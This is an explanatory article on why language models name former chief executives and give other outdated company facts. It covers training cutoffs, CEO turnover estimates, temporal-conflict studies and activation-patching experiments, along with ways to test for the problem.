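# Outdated Answers About Companies in Large Language Models: Why They Name Former Executives and How to Test for It

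## What does it mean for a model's answer about a company to be out of date?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from an enormous body of text and then writes text of its own. Its learning ends on some date, but companies go on replacing their chief executives, moving their offices and buying one another. The model can therefore keep giving outdated answers, which were once correct but are now wrong because the facts have changed.

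On 17 November 2026, Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, announced that its chief financial officer, Richard McPhail, would become chief executive on 23 November (Home Depot, 2026). He replaced Ted Decker, who had been chief executive since 2022 and stays on as chair of the board (Wenk, 2026). An appointment's effective date is the day it begins. Here it fell six days after the announcement, so on 20 November the right answer to "Who is the chief executive of Home Depot?" was still Ted Decker.

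A model asked that question in December may have finished learning in the spring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer's reference page for one of its strongest models, gives that model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. Relying only on its training, the model would most likely answer Decker and could name McPhail only by a lucky guess. The shareholder letter in Home Depot's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), written for the annual meeting of 21 May, is signed by Decker as chair, president and chief executive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ted Decker*, a short biography, gives him the same titles. Both were accurate when written, as were thousands of news stories from the same four years, so the model's training was not at fault.

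### How a model learns a name

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", in which the model has to predict the next word. Early in training, its predictions are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the actual next word a little more probable. It repeats this across millions of sentences. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains or edits the model again.

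If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, training assigns a penalty of −ln *p* and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a half-trained model gives "Ted" a probability of 1% after the words "The chief executive of Home Depot is", the penalty is about 4.6. Once the probability reaches 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so a sentence from 2023 pushes the weights towards "Ted Decker" whether or not Decker still has the job. Training takes no account of dates except as words in the text.

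Training does not leave behind a list of companies and their bosses. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases" in OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), and adds that a model keeps no access to the training data afterwards. The company was answering publishers' worries about copying at the time, and it concedes in the same post that a model does occasionally repeat a passage, most often one that appears on many websites. Still, the practical consequence holds. There is no row for Home Depot that a clerk could correct on 23 November. What remains is stored knowledge, meaning the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, with no search and no supplied document. (Research papers call it parametric knowledge.)

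A model's stated cutoff is the date up to which its developer says the training text runs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warns that the models may not know of later events. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest model. All of these dates precede the Home Depot announcement.

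An earlier change of chief executive at Walmart falls between the models' training cutoffs. On 14 November 2025 Walmart (2025) announced that John Furner would succeed Doug McMillon, who was to retire on 31 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ends before the announcement. Claude Fable 5's includes the announcement but ends while McMillon was still in office. GPT-6 Astra's covers about three months of Furner's tenure. GPT-6 Astra could still give the wrong name, because a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it answers test questions about a given kind of fact correctly, may be earlier than its stated cutoff. Some developers allow for this gap by giving two dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff, though both are June 2026 for that model.

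Whether a fact has changed since a model's cutoff is a separate question from whether the model's answer is outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines the change in the fact as drift. If *a*(*t*) is the recorded holder of a post at time *t*, the fact has drifted for a given model when *a*(cutoff) differs from *a*(now). For GPT-6 Astra, the Home Depot post has drifted and the Walmart post has not. A model can give an outdated answer even about a fact that has not drifted. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020. It named the former owner, Toshiba, although Sharp had been the right answer for some time before the model's cutoff.

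### The same model with search switched on

Many people who ask a chatbot the Home Depot question in December 2026 will get the right name, because the product around the model can look things up. In this process, called retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a private store and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then has a news story about McPhail to draw on when it writes its answer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so if someone asks the same model the same question a minute later with search off, it will probably name Decker.

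Products differ in who decides whether the model searches the web. According to *Web search*, a help page from the French developer Mistral, the user switches search on from a menu of tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that ChatGPT may choose to search based on the question, or the user can ask it to, but an employer's settings can restrict the feature. Anthropic's *Models overview* also treats web search as a tool that an administrator can disable. Two colleagues using what looks like the same product may therefore get different names, and a report that "the chatbot got it wrong" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it searched. Answers with search off measure the model's stored knowledge, while answers with search on also depend on the search engine and the documents.

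### Correct, outdated and unmatched names

Frank Blake stepped down as Home Depot's CEO on 1 November 2014 after seven years, according to Wahba (2014), *Home Depot CEO stepping down; US retail head gets top job*. Craig Menear succeeded him, and Ted Decker took over from Menear on 1 March 2022, according to Associated Press' *Home Depot Names Executive Ted Decker as New CEO* (2022). Possible answers to a question about the company's CEO asked in December 2026 can be classified as follows.

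| Name in the answer | Time as chief executive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Richard McPhail | since 23 November 2026 | correct |
| Ted Decker | March 2022 to November 2026 | outdated |
| Craig Menear | November 2014 to March 2022 | outdated |
| Frank Blake | seven years, to November 2014 | outdated |
| Ann-Marie Campbell | never | unmatched |

An answer is unmatched if it appears nowhere in the recorded history of the fact. Campbell is a plausible wrong answer because she became Home Depot's president and chief operating officer on the day McPhail took over. A made-up name would also be classed as unmatched.

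DyKnow, a benchmark that Mousavi and colleagues published in 2024, already marked answers as correct, outdated or incorrect, but applying these labels automatically is error-prone. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) compared DyKnow's automatic labels with human judgement. The human judges agreed with 69% of the "outdated" labels but only 32% of the "incorrect" ones, the least reliable of the three. Requiring the model to also give the start date of the office holder's term raised those figures to 95% and 58%, though "incorrect" remained the least reliable label.

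A name can fail to match the record for clerical reasons. Decker signs as "Edward P. Decker", and a scoring program that has only "Ted" on file may count a former chief executive as an invention. Elbadry and colleagues likewise caution that a gap in their recorded timeline or a missed alias can produce an unmatched answer, so the model did not necessarily make the name up. Other unmatched answers come from mix-ups. Asked who would be coaching the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered Bilić, who does not appear in the club's record. If that is Slaven Bilić, he once coached Lokomotiv Moscow, and the model may have confused the clubs' similar names.

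The two kinds of error have different consequences for the person asking. A letter addressed to Ted Decker as chief executive reaches the chair of the board, which is embarrassing at worst, but a contract or news story that gives him the wrong role is more serious. An outdated name is also harder to catch, because old biographies and articles that seem to confirm it stay online for years. A first search usually exposes an unmatched name, but that kind of error casts more doubt on the rest of the answer, since a model that supplies a stranger's name probably learned little about the company.

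Choosing a remedy requires separating outdated answers from other wrong answers. Suppose two models each name the right chief executive for 70 companies out of 100. For the other 30, the first model names a former chief executive 27 times and the second only 3 times. The first model's knowledge of most of these 30 companies is out of date, so training on newer text should help it a good deal. The second seems never to have learned about most of them, and newer text may not help if it covers them as thinly as the old text did. Giving it documents to read, or having it abstain when it does not know the answer, would help more. Editing the weights to replace individual facts also suits the first model better, but as Elbadry and colleagues point out, someone must first find the outdated facts.

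### Why executive names make a good test

A company usually has one chief executive at a time, so there is normally one right answer. Some companies appoint two people jointly, however, and test-makers have to screen for these cases. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which tests models on dated changes of office-holder, includes a change only if the new holder replaced the old one rather than joining them. Elbadry and colleagues keep only those years in which a single person held the post from January to December. That rule would exclude a question about Home Depot's chief executive in 2026. But their company questions are about chairs and owners, and Home Depot's chair has not changed, so whether an answer can be out of date depends on which post the question names.

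The changes also have dates, which companies have to publish. A listed American company reports the arrival or departure of a chief executive to the securities regulator under Item 5.02 of a Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Boardroom Alpha (2026) reproduces the one that Home Depot filed in August about Decker's leave. The weekly round-up by Fortune (2026) for 14–20 November lists McPhail's appointment with its effective date, along with a new finance chief at JPMorgan Chase who takes over only after the bank reports its first-quarter results for 2027. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, stores office-holders with start and end dates in machine-readable form. Its coverage of companies may be thin, since only 208 of the 8,746 records that *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* drew from it concern chief executives.

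Secondhand records contain errors, so a tester should decide in advance which dated source will serve as the current record for scoring each answer. Reuters' *Home Depot names insider McPhail CEO amid weak consumer spending* (2026) reports that Decker will "become" chair, though he had already signed with that title in the spring. It also shortens Ann-Marie Campbell's first name to Marie, and a program that matches names letter by letter would fail to match the two versions.

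Other facts about companies go out of date as well, and most are more awkward to score:

- **Headquarters** change seldom, but the right answer can be fuzzy even when nobody moves. Wenk calls Home Depot "Vinings-based", after the Atlanta suburb where it has its offices, while the company's own release carries an Atlanta dateline.
- **Owners** change when one company buys another. Home Depot has bought the building-materials suppliers SRS Distribution and GMS, and a model whose text ended before those purchases would describe both under their earlier owners.
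- **Revenue** goes out of date on a timetable. Reuters put Home Depot's third-quarter sales at $43.40 billion, a figure that will stop being the latest in about three months. A question about revenue has no single answer until it specifies the period.
- **Products** can turn over faster than any of these. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and labelled it the latest. Claude Fable 5.2 has already replaced it, and a training text that ends in June 2026 covers neither release.

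## How old is a model's knowledge, and how many chief executives change in that time?

A model's knowledge starts to age on the day its training text ends, usually months before the developer releases it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the day Home Depot announced McPhail's appointment. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, about six months before its release.

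The table gives stated cutoffs for models that people can still use in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the dates for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), which lists 20 models with links to the developers' documents, provides the dates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4. The table counts the months from each cutoff to 5 December 2026, starting at the end of the cutoff month if the developer names no day.

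| Model | Stated cutoff | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 6½ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9½ |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (no longer Google's newest) | January 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | 27 |

A newer model's knowledge is not always much more recent. GPT-6.2 Astra's text ends only 18 days after GPT-6 Astra's. Price is a poor guide too, since Anthropic's cheapest current model has the same cutoff as its most expensive. How long a business keeps an old model in its software matters more. A customer-service tool built on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, is now 16 months behind. Some models' knowledge is already old when they are released. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, 13 months after its cutoff.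 For many models, nobody outside the company can be sure of the cutoff date. Jozefiak found a cutoff published by the developer for only 10 of the 20 models, and could establish none for three of Mistral's.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

A model's training data usually contains little text from the final months before its stated cutoff. When a company names a new chief executive, the first text to appear is a press release and a day or two of news. Interviews, annual reports, biographies and passing mentions in other stories appear over the following years. If the training data stops three months after the appointment, it includes only the earliest of this text.

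One audit found that the stored knowledge of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of 1 June 2024, thins out around that date. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined about 100 million statements that researchers had collected by asking the model for facts about one subject, then about every named thing in its answers, and so on. Of these, 2.7 million contained a usable date. The most common year is 2020, and the number of statements drops steeply around the cutoff. The dated statements include 232 deaths that the model placed in 2024. The number of deaths falls sharply through the year, with fewer than 20 in June and the months after it.

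Deaths suit this purpose because no later event replaces them, so a missing death cannot be explained by the model giving an older answer. But 232 is a small number for a collection that covers about 1.2 million people. The collection method also favours people mentioned in other entries, and the recently dead have had less time to be mentioned, so some of the decline may come from how the researchers questioned the model. The peak at 2020 is even weaker evidence because the dates include everything from film releases to the founding of companies.

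The second cause is that old pages stay in the training text alongside new ones. Most developers draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web at regular intervals, and a copy made in 2023 is full of pages that nobody has touched since 2016. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out what this does to a model. They used the same penalty, −ln *p*, that drives training. Averaged over the *N* words of a text and turned back into an ordinary number, it gives a quantity called perplexity:

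perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p* )

Strictly, *N* counts tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. If a model gives every word of a text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity on that text is 10. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, and models generally predict text best when it closely resembles the text they trained on.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. They called the month with the lowest average, where the model fits Wikipedia's text best, the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

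The public training text of RedPajama, an open model family, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023, most of which came from Common Crawl. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in white space or citation numbering. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still ended up with copies of its articles from other sites.

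A comparison of two versions of one model, Pythia, gives strong evidence that the number of copies matters. Pythia's developers trained the first version on a collection that deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia as of March 2020, and its perplexity dips sharply at exactly that month. They trained the second on the same collection with the repeats removed. The sharp dip disappears, and the best fit moves to an earlier date.

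Company leaders tend to appear on pages of this kind, which people revise in place. A copy of Home Depot's Wikipedia article from mid-2019 would name Craig Menear, and one from March 2023 would name Ted Decker. If RedPajama's results for that article matched the average for the 5,000, it would predict the Menear version best. It would not necessarily answer "Menear" when asked, because Cheng and colleagues measured fit to whole passages and put no questions to the models. They found no such gap for *New York Times* articles, which do not change after publication. The models' perplexity on those articles started to rise in early 2020, just when their Common Crawl data ran out. So one model can have an effective cutoff close to the stated one for news and years earlier for reference pages.

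### Testing the cutoff with dated news

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the developers of the leading commercial models mostly do not disclose, but anyone can ask a model questions. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then manually selected the 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event, or about seven for each week. One of their examples of an acceptable question is on what date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive.

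The researchers told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500. The researchers put the scores in date order and used changepoint detection, a standard statistical procedure, to find where the average drops abruptly. The number of drops does not have to be set in advance, so the procedure can find several for one model.

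| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's scores were consistent with its developer's stated cutoff. They averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, when they fell and the model began declining to answer. gpt-oss-120b's average score dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff, and the model still attempted about two-thirds of the questions after the drop. All three models gave cutoffs earlier than their developers' dates, in one case by almost three years, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find out how recent its knowledge is.

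Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret because its average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model in phases, with a main body of text ending in early 2023 and a smaller supplement of later text. But their results show a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023 in at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. Nine companies probably didn't all end a phase of training in the same fortnight, so a shared cause seems more likely. The later questions may be harder, or a public source that all nine developers used may contain less text from after that point. For a model with two drops, the later one is therefore the better estimate of when its knowledge ends.

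These results probably overstate how current the models' knowledge of companies is. Each news story in the test had appeared in ten outlets on average, while the appointment of a chief executive at a mid-sized manufacturer may get two paragraphs in the trade press. The models in the table date from 2025, and a ten-month gap in one of them doesn't show how large the gap will be in its successors.

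### How often companies change chief executive

The 500 large American companies in the Standard and Poor's 500 index appointed 59 new chief executives in 2025, a rate of 11.8%. Companies in the broader Standard and Poor's 1500, which adds medium-sized and smaller companies, appointed 168, or 11.2%. About 3,600 large and mid-sized companies worldwide appointed 411, or 11.4%.

These figures are not independent, because the 59 appointments are among the 168 and the worldwide count probably includes many of the same companies. The 1,000 smaller companies, those in the 1500 but not the 500, had 109 appointments, or 10.9%, so size seems to make little difference to the rate. A rate of 11.8% a year corresponds to an average stay of about eight and a half years. Turnover was lower in the first half of 2026.

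### The expected share of outdated names

Those rates make it possible to estimate how many names a model will have wrong simply because time has passed. Let *r* be the average number of changes per company per year and *t* the number of years since the cutoff. Cut the period into *n* short slices. In each slice a company changes its chief executive with probability of about *rt*/*n*, so the probability that it gets through all of them without a change is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices become shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The expected share of companies with at least one change, and so the share of names that have gone out of date, is

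1 − exp(−*rt*)

With *r* = 0.118, the rate for the 500 large companies in 2025, the formula gives:

| Time since cutoff | A model with that stated cutoff | Outdated names | Out of 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5% | 24 |
| 7 months | GPT-6 Astra | 7% | 33 |
| 12 months | | 11% | 56 |
| 18 months | | 16% | 81 |
| 22 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 97 |
| 24 months | | 21% | 105 |
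| 27 months | Llama 4 | 23% | 117 |

Multiplying the rate by the time would slightly overstate the number of companies for which the model names a former chief executive. Over 18 months the 500 companies can expect 88 or 89 changes, but some of those are second changes at the same company, where the model's answer was already wrong. Repeat changes also affect the estimate of *r*. If the 59 appointments in 2025 were all at different companies, 11.8% is the share with at least one change, the underlying rate is nearer 12.6%, and the estimate for 18 months rises from 81 companies to 86.

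### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate assumes that *r* is constant, but it is based on only one year, and the slower first half of 2026 suggests that 2025 may have been unusually busy. At a rate of 9% a year, the figure for 18 months would be 63 companies. However, at the 2025 rate we would expect about 30 changes in the index in half a year, give or take about five by chance, so one slow half-year is only weak evidence that 2025 was unusual.

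Changes are also unevenly spread through the year, because boards often have a new chief executive start at the beginning of a calendar or financial year, as Walmart did with John Furner on 1 February. In early December, no January has passed since Claude Fable 5.2's June cutoff, so the table's figure of 24 companies may be too high for that model now and too low in February. A model that has learned of a coming change and its effective date, as Claude Fable 5 may have with Furner's, could in principle answer correctly for some weeks or months past its cutoff.

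The chance of a change also varies between companies, since a chief executive in the first year is more likely to stay than one at retirement age. This variation has little effect on the expected share of outdated names. If half the companies change chief executives at a rate of 4% a year and the other half at 19.6%, the average is still 11.8%. After two years, the expected share of outdated names is 20.1%, compared with 21.0% when all companies have the same rate.

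The expected number of outdated names is the same whether or not companies change chief executives independently of one another, because averages add up either way, but the spread around that number can differ. If the changes are independent, the number of outdated names at 18 months averages 81 with a standard deviation of about eight, so a result between 65 and 97 would be unremarkable. A recession in which many chief executives lose their jobs at once would widen that range, so the formula alone can't show that a model with 110 outdated names is unusually poor.

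The weakest assumption is that the model knew every name at its cutoff. The first correction is to measure *t* from the effective cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b, the stated cutoff of July 2024 was 28 months ago, which gives 24% outdated names. The drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured was 39 months ago, which gives 32%, a difference of almost 40 companies in 500.

The model will also have failed to learn some names in the first place. If it could correctly name a share *k* of chief executives at the cutoff, it will still be right about *k* × exp(−*rt*) and outdated on *k* × (1 − exp(−*rt*)). With *k* at 90%, about 75% of its answers after 18 months will be correct and 15% outdated, and for the remaining 10% it will name someone else or give no name. A realistic *k* is hard to estimate. When Ghosh and colleagues had another model check a sample of GPT-4.1's statements against web search results,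 69% of those about business were true and 23% false, among the worst results of the seven subjects they compared. Those statements covered many obscure firms and many kinds of fact, so *k* should be higher for the chief executives of America's largest companies, though still below 100%.

The formula can also underestimate the number of outdated answers, because it counts only posts that changed hands after the cutoff. A model may still name the previous executive when the replacement happened a year or two before the cutoff and both names were in its training text.

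## Why does a model name the former chief executive when its training data also named the new one?

GPT-6 Astra may have learned that John Furner runs Walmart and still answer "Doug McMillon". Researchers call this a temporal conflict, in which a model can produce the newer fact but gives the older one by default. The usual explanation is that a long-serving former chief executive appears in far more of the training text than the successor.

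### How a model picks a name

A model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the question and what it has already written. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Helen" a probability of 50%, and then gives "Marsh" 80% after "Helen", the probability of "Helen Marsh" is 40%.

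Take an invented company, Brantwick Foods, with invented numbers. Helen Marsh ran it for nine years, and David Reyes replaced her one year before the model's cutoff. The training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The chief executive of Brantwick Foods is". Of these, 900 go on to name Marsh and 100 name Reyes. If the model gives Marsh a probability of *p* and Reyes the remaining 1 − *p*, its average penalty over the 1,000 sentences is

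−0.9 × ln *p* − 0.1 × ln(1 − *p*)

| Probability of Marsh | Probability of Reyes | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.47 |

The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the mix of names in the text, so training pushes the model towards 90% for Marsh. Software that picks the most probable token each time will then always answer "Marsh". Software that draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will answer "Reyes" about one time in ten, which is one reason two people can get different names from the same model.

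Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 sentences start with "In 2025", Reyes's first year, and that 45 of those name Reyes. The model can lower its penalty further by learning that these words make Reyes likely. It will then answer "Marsh" to the plain question and "Reyes" when the question starts with "In 2025", although its weights are the same both times.

Zhao and Zhu (2026) give the general rule in *Specialists Learn Faster*. Using the year lowers the minimum penalty a predictor can reach by the conditional mutual information between the year and the answer, which measures how much knowing the year narrows down the answer. If every Brantwick sentence included a year, and the year always determined the name, using it would cut the minimum penalty from 0.33 to zero.

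The same paper shows that frequency matters because of the order of the training text. Zhao and Zhu trained small models on invented biographies of at least 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. The people sometimes changed employers during that period. Models trained on the records in shuffled order could answer questions about any of the years. Models trained on each person's records in date order did best on the period they had just read and forgot earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a model doesn't favor an appointment because it is recent.

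### Evidence that frequency matters

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, concluded that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in the training text, and also on the wording of the prompt. Some later studies could check the effect of frequency against actual counts because a few developers publish their training text. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how easily a passage before a question changes the answer of one of the Pythia models. The more often a subject and its answer had occurred together in the training text, the less the passage changed the answer. The correlation was −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so frequency explains only a small part of the differences.

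*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) extended this kind of test to 31 models and found that larger models tend to give the memorised answer even when the prompt contradicts it, as do models asked about more frequently mentioned subjects. But the effect of frequency varied between models, and rephrasing the question could change the result substantially. How often words appear together in the training text also seems to affect what a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often each year shares a sentence with words such as "was", "is" and "will" in the training text of OLMo 2, another open model. The model's predictions were closer to those counts than random baselines were.

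None of these studies compared two successive holders of the same post, which is the comparison that matters for an outdated chief executive.

### A test on 8,746 handovers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues made that comparison in June 2026 in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They ask each question *q* twice, once plainly and once with a cue *c* that places it in the newer holder's term. One of their cases is Deutsche Telekom, where Timotheus Höttges succeeded René Obermann on 1 January 2014. The plain question is "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?" and the dated one would be "As of 2014, who was the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?" A model has a temporal conflict about the post if both of these hold:

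P(old | *q*) > P(new | *q*)

P(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old | *q*, *c*)

The older name is more probable after the plain question, and the newer name is much more probable after the question that includes a date. When counting cases, the researchers required only that the newer name score higher, by any margin. The score is the average log-probability per token, because a long name multiplies more probabilities than a short one and would otherwise be penalized for its length.

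The handovers took place between 2010 and 2024. Besides the 208 chief executives, they cover 3,583 heads of government, 2,391 head coaches, 2,381 chairs and 183 heads of state. A handover only counted if the earlier holder had served at least 180 days, long enough to leave some trace in the training text. The four models are small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All are base models, which continue a text and have not been trained as chat assistants.

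The old and new names can conflict only in a model that learned the newer one, so the researchers filtered the records separately for each model. They kept a record if the newer name scored at least −3 after the dated question, which corresponds to an average probability of about 5% per token.

| Model | Older name ahead, plain question | Newer name ahead, dated question | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those |
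|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B (Alibaba) | 53.0% | 47.5% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 54.4% | 47.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (Mistral) | 54.0% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 54.0% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The first column of results is weak evidence of a preference for former office-holders. A model that had learned neither name would favour the former office-holder about half the time. With 8,746 records, chance would move that figure by only about half a percentage point, so the preference is real but small. Part of it probably comes from handovers missing from the model's training data.

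The filter is meant to remove facts to which the model gives very low probability, but it is lenient. Suppose a name has four tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 90%, because the rest of the name is easy to guess once it has begun. The average log-probability is −1.8, so the record passes, although the model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.07%. The conflict rates of 4–10% therefore probably include some of these facts. The collection also contains only handovers, so the rates do not estimate how often a user would encounter the problem.

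The date cue sometimes switched a model's answer from the newer name to the older one. Before filtering, it switched 7.3% of Llama's records from the older name to the newer one, but the newer name's total share rose only from 46.0% to 50.5%, so about 2.8% of records must have switched the other way. For the smallest model, 2.4% switched to the newer name and 1.9% switched the other way. Many of that model's apparent conflicts may only reflect the rewording of a question about people it has learned little about. This explanation is less convincing for Llama, because the gap between its two figures is larger.

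Next the researchers put a short prefix such as "In 2014:" in front of the plain question for the conflict cases. The smallest model favored the newer name in 61% of cases, and the other three did so in 78–81%. These cases counted as conflicts only because they had already switched to the newer name under the "As of" wording, so the result measures how often that switch survives a rewording. Random switches would survive about half the time, so 81% is good evidence that Llama had learned the newer names, while 61% is much less convincing.

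Telling the models to answer with the current fact, without giving a date, worked in only 15–42% of cases. The frequency explanation would predict this, since an article from 2012 also describes the chief executive at the time as the current one.

All these figures compare the scores of two given names. When the researchers let the models write freely on a held-out set of conflict cases, the models named the newer holder at most 21% of the time, whatever the prompt. Often they gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Chat models would be less likely to do this, but the study left them out because chat training makes it harder to see what a model learned from its training text.

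In the three larger models, chief executives had the second-highest conflict rate of the five posts, after heads of state, but with only 208 records, that ranking is uncertain. The facts in conflict varied widely by model. Only six of the 1,287 records that showed a conflict in at least one model did so in all four, so a list of problem companies made for one model would be of little use for another.

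The study tests the frequency explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. It does not count how often each name appears in the training text, which the developers of these models do not publish. Conflicts in the three larger models were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Those dates are late enough for the former executive's name to have appeared more often in the training text, and early enough for the text to have included the successor. This fits the frequency explanation, but any other explanation in which the model has learned both names would predict much the same pattern.

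### Looking for the preference inside the model

These models process a question through 28 or 32 layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Activation patching is used to find which layers affect an answer. The researchers ran the dated question and saved its last token's activations at one layer. They then ran the plain question, replaced its last token's activations at the same layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) applied the same technique to contradictory facts in invented biographies.

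Patching at each model's best layer switched the preference to the newer name in 72–85% of conflict cases. Patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect, so the date seems to influence the choice of name only in the later layers. Llama's best layer is its last, where the copied activations are close to a finished prediction, so a high rate there is little evidence of where the preference arises.

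For a more demanding test, the researchers looked for a single change to the activations that would favour newer names in general. They subtracted the activations for the plain question from those for the dated one, averaged the differences over many conflict cases, and called the result Δ. They then added a multiple of Δ to the activations *h* of a plain question:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*Δ

Here *α* sets the strength of the push. This single-direction edit switched 29–62% of conflict cases to the newer name. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in a random direction, which switched 18–31%. In the larger Qwen model, the edit switched 62% of cases and the random push switched 18%. In Mistral the figures were 29% and 24%, so the evidence for a special direction in that model is weak. The random push also switched nearly a third of Llama's cases, which suggests that many of these preferences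 were close to a tie.

On subjects not used to construct Δ, the edit switched 32–54% of conflicts, but it also changed which name ranked higher in about 15–21% of control records that had no conflict. It does not change the model's weights and must be reapplied for each question. The researchers present it as a way to study the model, and including a date in the question worked better in all four models.

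Using the edit in practice would also require knowing which questions involve a conflict, and the study's attempt to detect them failed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations and tested it on subjects it had not seen. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen non-conflict, was between 0.47 and 0.66 across the four models, where 0.5 is chance. At the chosen threshold, the classifier caught only 3–23% of the conflicts, and the edit then corrected 3–8%. For Mistral, the classifier also wrongly flagged 26% of the chief-executive questions that had no conflict. An earlier version had looked better because some subjects appeared in both the training and the test data.

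Detecting conflicts differs from detecting drift, where the newer name may be missing from the model altogether. Other researchers have tried to change a model's default answers by training it further towards a target year.

### Do larger models do the same?

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on evolveQA, a set of 922 questions drawn from date-stamped announcements by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how many of Amazon's data-centre regions support its search service Kendra, which changes as Amazon extends the service. The researchers scored each model against the latest answer published before that model's stated training cutoff, so the right answer could have been in its training text.

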